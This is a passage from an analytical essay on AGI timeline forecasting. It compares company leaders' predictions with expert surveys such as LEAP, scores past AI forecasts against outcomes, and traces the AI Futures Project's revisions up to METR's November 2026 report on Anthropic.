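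This should affect surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and their answers are usually anonymous. AI Impacts' rough estimate puts the difference between predictions in public statements and in surveys at up to a decade. Even a decade would explain only about half of the gap between the predictions of today's company leaders and those of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

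### The LEAP panel

A fairer comparison would put the same questions to every group and reward accurate answers. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this in June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

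LEAP surveys experts about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. It pays them $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accurate forecasts. A panelist who exaggerates to impress investors would therefore give up a chance of winning money, but the prizes are probably too small to matter to anyone with valuable shares.

The four groups of experts gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. They wrote that this raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are unusually optimistic.

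The survey is weaker evidence about the leading companies than it seems. Half of the 408 comparisons don't involve the industry group. Only 20 of that group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the survey could easily miss a real difference. Staff of the top AI laboratories, a wider category, made up 18% of the people invited to join the panel but only 8% of those who responded. The researchers gave their answers extra weight to compensate, but that works only if the staff who replied think like those who didn't. People who expect AGI in two years may have been less likely to reply because they felt too busy.

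The members of the public mostly expected slower progress than experts did, but the order of the groups depends on the question. These are their median forecasts from the 2025 and 2026 surveys:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs discovered with AI in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
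| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Of the groups compared, superforecasters expected the least from self-driving cars but the most from AI in medicine. They also predicted that AI would complete long software tasks two years earlier than experts predicted. If experts were optimistic about AI because their careers depended on it, they should have been the most optimistic group on every question.

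### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP also described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but changes little. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. The public gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher chance than the experts did, at 26%.

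Murphy and colleagues contrasted this with statements by company leaders. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Murphy and colleagues summarised the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but they also quoted a later estimate from Hassabis. He said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly towards the lower end, which means 2030 at the earliest.

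Executives in the wider industry disagree even more. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Salesforce sells AI products, so he gains from enthusiasm about AI, but he gains much less if customers think AGI will soon make his software unnecessary.

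The blogger titotal pointed out a flaw in the 23% figure in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 23% for rapid progress if they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. titotal thinks that many respondents misread the question, so the average probably mixes two kinds of answer. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings were unaffected.

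*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by some of the same researchers, found even less confidence in rapid progress. It surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026 using similar scenarios. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14% and the slow one 39%. Superforecasters gave them 13% and 45%, and the public 18% and 41%.

The study includes 27 employees of AI companies, but reports their answers together with those of 25 policy researchers, so we can't tell whether the employees expected faster progress. The combined group disagreed widely, with the middle half of its members giving the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. Karger and colleagues found that people generally disagreed more within groups than between them, which would be surprising if employers largely determined people's forecasts.

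The heads of the companies are still much more confident than either panel, but their statements aren't survey answers. If a journalist had asked 27 ordinary employees for a date and printed only the most striking reply, we would probably think the employees were very confident too.

### What would show that a job changes someone's forecast

Insiders could predict earlier dates than outsiders without being biased, because they know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its staff could work with a model much better than anything the public had seen. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed their scenario.

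Early access to new models should make someone's forecasts more accurate, but not always earlier. If a new model is disappointing, the lab's staff find out first and should move their dates later. Outsiders should catch up when the model is released. So if private knowledge is the main reason insiders predict earlier dates, the public's dates should follow theirs after several months, and insiders should do better on questions about the next year.

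To tell whether having something to gain causes early predictions, we would need to follow the same people as they join and leave AI companies. If optimists choose to work there, they should predict early dates both before they join and after they leave. If pay or colleagues cause the early dates, people's predictions should move earlier once they join, and back towards other people's after they leave and sell their shares. Knowing about impressive unreleased models should also lead people to predict earlier dates, but that knowledge goes out of date gradually after they leave.

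A study of whether joining a company makes people predict earlier dates would need a comparison group, because everyone's dates have been moving. Suppose two researchers both expect AGI in 2040. A year later, one has joined a company and says 2032, while the other has stayed at a university and says 2035. Five of the first researcher's eight years of change probably come from news they both saw, so only the other three could come from the new job. Ideally, the comparison group would be people who turned down an offer or narrowly missed getting one, since they probably shared the joiners' initial optimism.

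A few well-known people have kept predicting early dates after leaving AI companies. Kokotajlo already expected AGI around 2030 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and he kept predicting early dates after he left in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had worked for Google for about ten years when he decided in 2023 that AI smarter than people was much closer than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected. He resigned that May and did not return to his old estimate. It is hard to explain either man's prediction by his salary.

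Sceptics can also have something to gain. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so his doubts about language models now help sell his company's approach.

These three are famous partly for their opinions, so their cases don't show what happens to most people. LEAP could eventually do better, because it plans to repeat old questions and has data on where its panelists work. But it may not have enough people. If 15% of the 20 panelists at those five companies leave each year, there will be only three departures a year to study.

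### Cultured meat

Promoters of other technologies have also predicted dates, and enough of those dates have passed to count the failures. In 2021 Neil Dullaghan of the research organisation Rethink Priorities published *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, which covered 273 predictions about meat grown from animal cells. Most came from the companies making it. Of the 84 predictions whose dates had passed, nine (11%) were right. Another 40 were due at the end of that year and looked likely to fail. If they all did, the success rate would fall to 7%.

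Hampton Creek, a Californian food company, said in 2017 that it would have cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018. The company, renamed Eat Just, made its first sale two years late, in December 2020, at a restaurant in Singapore. The quantities were tiny, and cultured meat has remained rare since then.

The list shows that the companies' own dates were nearly useless, though many of the failures aren't independent, since one company's delay can make several of its predictions wrong. People who thought cultured meat would never work had little reason to give a date, so the list can't show whether they would have done better.

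### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars made fast progress at first. In a 2004 race organised by the American military's research agency, no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a desert course of roughly 140 miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

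Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Zimmer's prediction missed by much more. Murphy and colleagues put self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, and that share would have to grow about 185-fold to reach half. Brin had predicted only that the technology would be available, while Zimmer had also predicted that it would become cheap and common.

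Some LEAP panelists had this history in mind. One explained a forecast of slow AI progress partly by noting that Musk had talked about autonomous driving for ages and the results had always been worse than he said.

### Fusion power

Fusion has the worst record of the three. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on nuclear energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity.

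Promoters of fusion could also point to a measured trend. Physicists track progress with the triple product, which is the fuel's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best result doubled roughly every two years. Then it stalled, largely because further progress needed a much bigger machine. Several governments agreed in 2006 to build one, called ITER, and expected to switch it on in 2016. They now expect research to begin in 2034.

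Low funding was part of the problem. A 1976 American government plan said that a demonstration power station could be running by about 1990 if spending rose sharply, but might never be built if spending stayed low. Spending stayed low, so it would be unfair to count 1990 as a failed prediction.

Private companies have since gone back to predicting fusion within a few years. Helion, a fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million, said in 2021 that it expected to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it missed that date. In 2023 it agreed to start supplying Microsoft with fusion power in 2028, the same year as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher.

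### Whether AI's record looks similar

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and found that only one had come true. Five is far too few to compare with the 84 predictions about cultured meat, although the record looks rather similar. The site also deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, and one of the failures is Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists, which has little to do with what company leaders have predicted since 2023.

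Counting failures also treats a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. AI predictions look much better than fusion predictions when judged by the length of the delay. AI company leaders were off by at most a factor of three, by Todd's rule of thumb. Bhabha predicted fusion power within 20 years, and it has already taken more than 70. AI companies are also selling what they have built, while fusion companies are not selling any electricity.

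Progress toward AGI may still slow down as progress on self-driving cars did. Self-driving cars needed one year to go from failing the desert race to finishing it, then another 15 to carry the public without a driver. They first had to handle rare situations, such as a child running into the road, almost perfectly. A programmer can use AI that writes good code nine times out of ten, because she can check it and fix the rest. But AGI as LEAP defines it has to do 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, including occupations where mistakes are dangerous or hard to notice, and the last few occupations could take much longer than the first.

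In fusion, a measured exponential trend stopped when the next step became too expensive. AI companies can train and test a new model in months, while ITER will have taken nearly three decades from agreement to first experiments, so AI researchers get many more chances to find out what works. They also have far more money. If that money ran out too soon, the trend in task length could also flatten, and forecasters who had extended it to 2028 would be wrong for a reason that had little to do with whether they owned shares.

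## Whether recent forecasts were too early or too late

Nobody can score a prediction of AGI by 2028 yet. But forecasters have also predicted smaller milestones, such as test scores, sales and mathematical proofs, and many of those dates have passed. AI usually reached them sooner than forecasters expected, with company leaders' predictions the main exception.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

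Three of the questions asked how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted high-school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

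| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four outcomes independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

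The experts did better on AI, but the same optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so someone who trusts specialists over superforecasters on AI needs a reason that applies to AI in particular.

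Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is only weak evidence in favor of extending AI trends, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and almost any simple rule will do well on those.

The tournament's question about AGI itself is still open. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

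### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more optimistic than most AI researchers. Epoch AI scored their median forecasts:

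| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
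| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly because of when the survey ran. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), that was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, and without them the overall forecast would have been at least 16 points too low.

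Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. A better one would have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far short of the 4.8-fold growth that occurred.

Scoring the survey also required judgement. One question was whether OpenAI would report that a model had reached its "high" risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance. OpenAI changed its risk categories in April 2025, and AI Digest concluded that the question no longer had an answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, and as an example of forecasters underestimating AI.

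### Todd's review of the next 18 months

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, in August 2025, and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. His forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's. On the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, only a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

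Forecasts of how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability went out of date even faster. When LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

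He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misread low test scores. He now thinks that if some amount of progress raises AI's score on a test from 2% to 4%, the same amount would raise a score of 10% to 20%. He had been inclined to expect 12%.

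Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, and he thinks that forecast may have been too optimistic.

Todd is scoring himself, and he has a reason to favor the finding that nearly everybody underestimated AI, because he argued in 2025 that AGI could come by 2030. But he reports his own misses, and other people can check most of the numbers. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too low.

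### A Millennium Prize Problem

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

Forecasters did only a little better in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027.

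The doubters had sensible reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, and those who had worked on the others had spent whole careers without success. One panelist pointed out that Olympiad problems need only known techniques and an afternoon's work. Some of the doubt was about the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and the award. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but they were answering a stricter question, which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)).

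A single solution doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because something with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which makes luck a poor explanation.

Hassabis was much closer. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would do so within "a year or year and a half", which meant by July 2026. OpenAI solved one two months after that. Panelists who gave AI a high chance often cited his statement as evidence, while those who gave it a low chance mostly didn't mention it or dismissed what companies say. Ignoring him made people's forecasts worse in this case, even though he had something to gain from the prediction.

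### How far behind *AI 2027* the world is

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions that can be checked against events as they happen. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. If something the scenario expected to take two years took three, the pace would be 67%. In February 2026 they estimated an overall pace of about 65% on measurable predictions. They raised this to about 75% in July, with more data, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70–90%.

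The scenario was too fast on benchmark scores and company valuations but too slow on revenue. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario's revenue figure for the largest company was $38 billion, far below the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning by Todd's figures.

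The overall pace depends on how these results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave the lowest estimate, between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. They also admitted that their original graph of task length contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model should have shown.

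These percentages imply fairly short delays. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, two years of predicted progress takes 27 to 34 months, so something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. This assumes that the pace stays the same through the hardest part of the scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 tests that part directly.

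### What the companies predicted

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in autumn 2025, concluded that this had not happened by the first deadline, though it called the situation complicated. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He was probably right about Anthropic, but most people who heard him in March would have thought he meant programmers everywhere.

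The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how useful the AI is. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff said AI was making them only 20–40% faster while it was probably writing most of their code.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, although Altman said only that it "may" happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo were more generous about a similar prediction of their own, that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025. They cited Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by September 2025 was earning more than $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. By then, agents had changed the output of some software teams, but of few other workplaces.

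He did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 are a good example.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is more important, and still open. Redwood Research made it testable by listing what such AI should be able to do, including nearly all AI research and the great majority of office work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first:

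| Date | Speed-up for AI company engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does nearly all the engineering | Nearly all |

AI is far behind this schedule when measured by the length of tasks it can complete. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering work. That would reduce the 27-hour horizon of public models to 13.5 hours, which is less than two working days.

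Whether AI's effect on coding speed is ahead of or behind the forecasts depends on whose estimate one uses. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI was making them about four times as fast at coding, which would put the company ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues report that METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated in August that the speed-up was about two times.

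By November, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Redwood Research's schedule required a much larger change by then. Redwood's prediction could still come true, because unreleased models may be well ahead of public ones.

Redwood Research was also too cautious. It extended METR's trend and expected AI to succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. Public models had passed that level by November, on a harder set of tasks. So far, progress has been faster than a well-informed sceptic expected and slower than Anthropic expected.

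### Who picks the questions

AI Forecast Ledger counts one success in five forecasts, which seems to contradict Todd. The four misses are Hinton's claim about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The success is Olympiad gold. Someone who instead chose forecasts about FrontierMath, company revenue and a Millennium Prize Problem would conclude that forecasters had been much too cautious.

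The Ledger's list will tend to make forecasters look too optimistic, because people are loudest about dramatic and imminent events. Tests can create the opposite impression. Their designers aim for problems that current models can't solve, and forecasters who take that difficulty as a guide to the future will usually underestimate progress. These biases are less of a concern for the 2022 tournament, because its organisers wrote the questions years before they knew the answers and scored everyone on the same ones.

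The wording of a prediction also leaves room for generous scoring. The State of AI Report (2026) had predicted that a Chinese company would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. It counted the prediction as correct because a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first in a web development ranking, though it acknowledged that this was not an overall lead.

### Bias and overconfidence

Forecasters can be biased in one direction, misjudge how certain to be, or both. Suppose one forecaster predicts that AI will score 50% on each of two tests, and is nearly certain that each score will fall between 45% and 55%. AI then scores 30% on one and 70% on the other. Her forecasts were right on average, so she has no bias, but she was badly overconfident. A second forecaster also predicts 50% on both tests, but allows for anything from 20% to 80%. If AI scores 70% on both, his forecasts were too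 low each time, but the scores were within his range.

The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to forecast AI's progress and say how sure they were. He found that they were generally overconfident. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also overconfident, and they expected slower progress than occurred. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold in 2025.

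Someone who learns that forecasts have been too slow should move her AGI date earlier, but if she learns that forecasters have been overconfident, she should widen her range to include both earlier and later dates. A person who is surprised by fast progress and moves her date from 2040 to 2029, while remaining as certain as before, has not corrected for overconfidence.

Forecasters with similar evidence can give ranges of very different widths. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, a range of just over three years. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, more than 43 years. If AI companies still need their software engineers in 2032, the automated coder will have missed Kokotajlo's range but could still arrive within Lifland's.

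### Test scores, revenue and the wider economy

Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he reports that they were right. AI revenue has grown surprisingly fast, but the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is equal to only about a third of 1% of the American economy, and some of it came from other countries.

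Use of AI at work has also grown faster than forecasters expected. Most thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. But assisting with a task may save only a few minutes, so use can grow for a long time before it shows up in national statistics.

An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The revenue forecasts of 2025 and 2026 were too low, however, so forecasters haven't always overestimated AI's economic effects.

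Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has long argued for later AGI dates. Epoch AI cites him as an example of someone who predicts a late date because he thinks test scores are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, not because he expects the scores to rise slowly.

Erdil and Kokotajlo compared their views on a podcast on 27 November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

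## Whether forecasters revise on new evidence or follow one another

Since 2025, many AGI forecasters have changed their predicted dates, often in the same direction and within weeks of each other. They could have been responding to the same evidence, copying each other, or both. The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project, the small group that published *AI 2027*, because its members publish their dates and usually explain their changes.

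### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

By AGI the group means AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Both moved later that year and earlier in 2026. The last three rows of this table are about the automated coder, which would take over the work of a company's software engineers:

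| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

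The AI Futures Project gives reasons for most of the changes to its members' forecasts in 2025. Kokotajlo changed his forecast in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and in November said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his forecast in July because the group had corrected errors in its model and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed it again in November after early results from a new model.

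In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for both milestones about a year and a half earlier. They had thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing results for newer AI systems, Kokotajlo revised this estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

The August change was smaller, six to eight months. By then the group had two more ways to estimate the date, one from how much AI speeds up engineers and one from AI companies' revenue, and both gave dates close to the original method's. The group also decided that its dates would now assume companies go as fast as they technically can. The authors had not previously agreed on whether to allow for government restrictions, so part of the change may come from the new assumption.

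On 10 November 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They count AI as reaching this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had been the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast moved further, since in August he had not expected even an automated coder until January 2030. The group now gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

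Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a report by METR on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, about five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

### Why the scenario kept its title

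Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his co-authors began writing the *AI 2027* scenario and 2028 when it came out. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

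Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that his group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of in 2027.

The AI Futures Project objected to a *Guardian* article with almost the same headline, and to several others. Some had compared the group's old mode with a new median, and some had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later. In a LessWrong discussion of the group's post, one of its authors said they had emailed every publication, and that only one had replied, denying any mistake.

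The journalists' mistake was understandable. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently, and its website had shown Lifland's numbers by default. But the confusion made an ordinary revision look like a retreat, because anyone who thought the forecasters were sure of 2027 would have seen them abandon that forecast in January and return to it in November.

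### The mood in 2025

Other forecasters moved in the same directions. In an early 2026 podcast episode on the question *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the charity Todd co-founded, recalled that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had persuaded many people early in 2025 that AGI was close. In the second half of the year, opinion shifted to dates even later than before those models appeared. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Irish Examiner that people were moving their dates later "as they realise how jagged AI performance is", meaning that AI can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

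Some people had good reasons for this shift beyond a change of mood. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, Ryan Greenblatt explained that he had thought AI might make a sudden leap in 2025 and reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. It didn't, although progress was faster than usual, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. He now thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028.

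A forecaster can reasonably move her AGI date later even when progress has sped up. Suppose she gives a sudden leap a 30% chance, and thinks AGI by 2028 is 40% likely if the leap happens and 10% likely if it doesn't. Her overall chance is 19%. If no leap comes, she should lower it to 10%, even if progress was faster than the year before. So forecasters who move their dates later in a year of rapid progress aren't necessarily following one another.

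Kokotajlo's change that August is harder to classify. He recommended Greenblatt's analysis and moved his own median after the two talked. Greenblatt may have given him an argument he hadn't considered, which would count as new evidence, or he may have deferred to Greenblatt out of respect, and it may well have been both.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The mood changed again after METR published its report on 5 November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that a small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Much of METR's published analysis used an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. METR estimated that the new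 rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

Readers could check only part of the report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. For example, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but its evidence for this is not public. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

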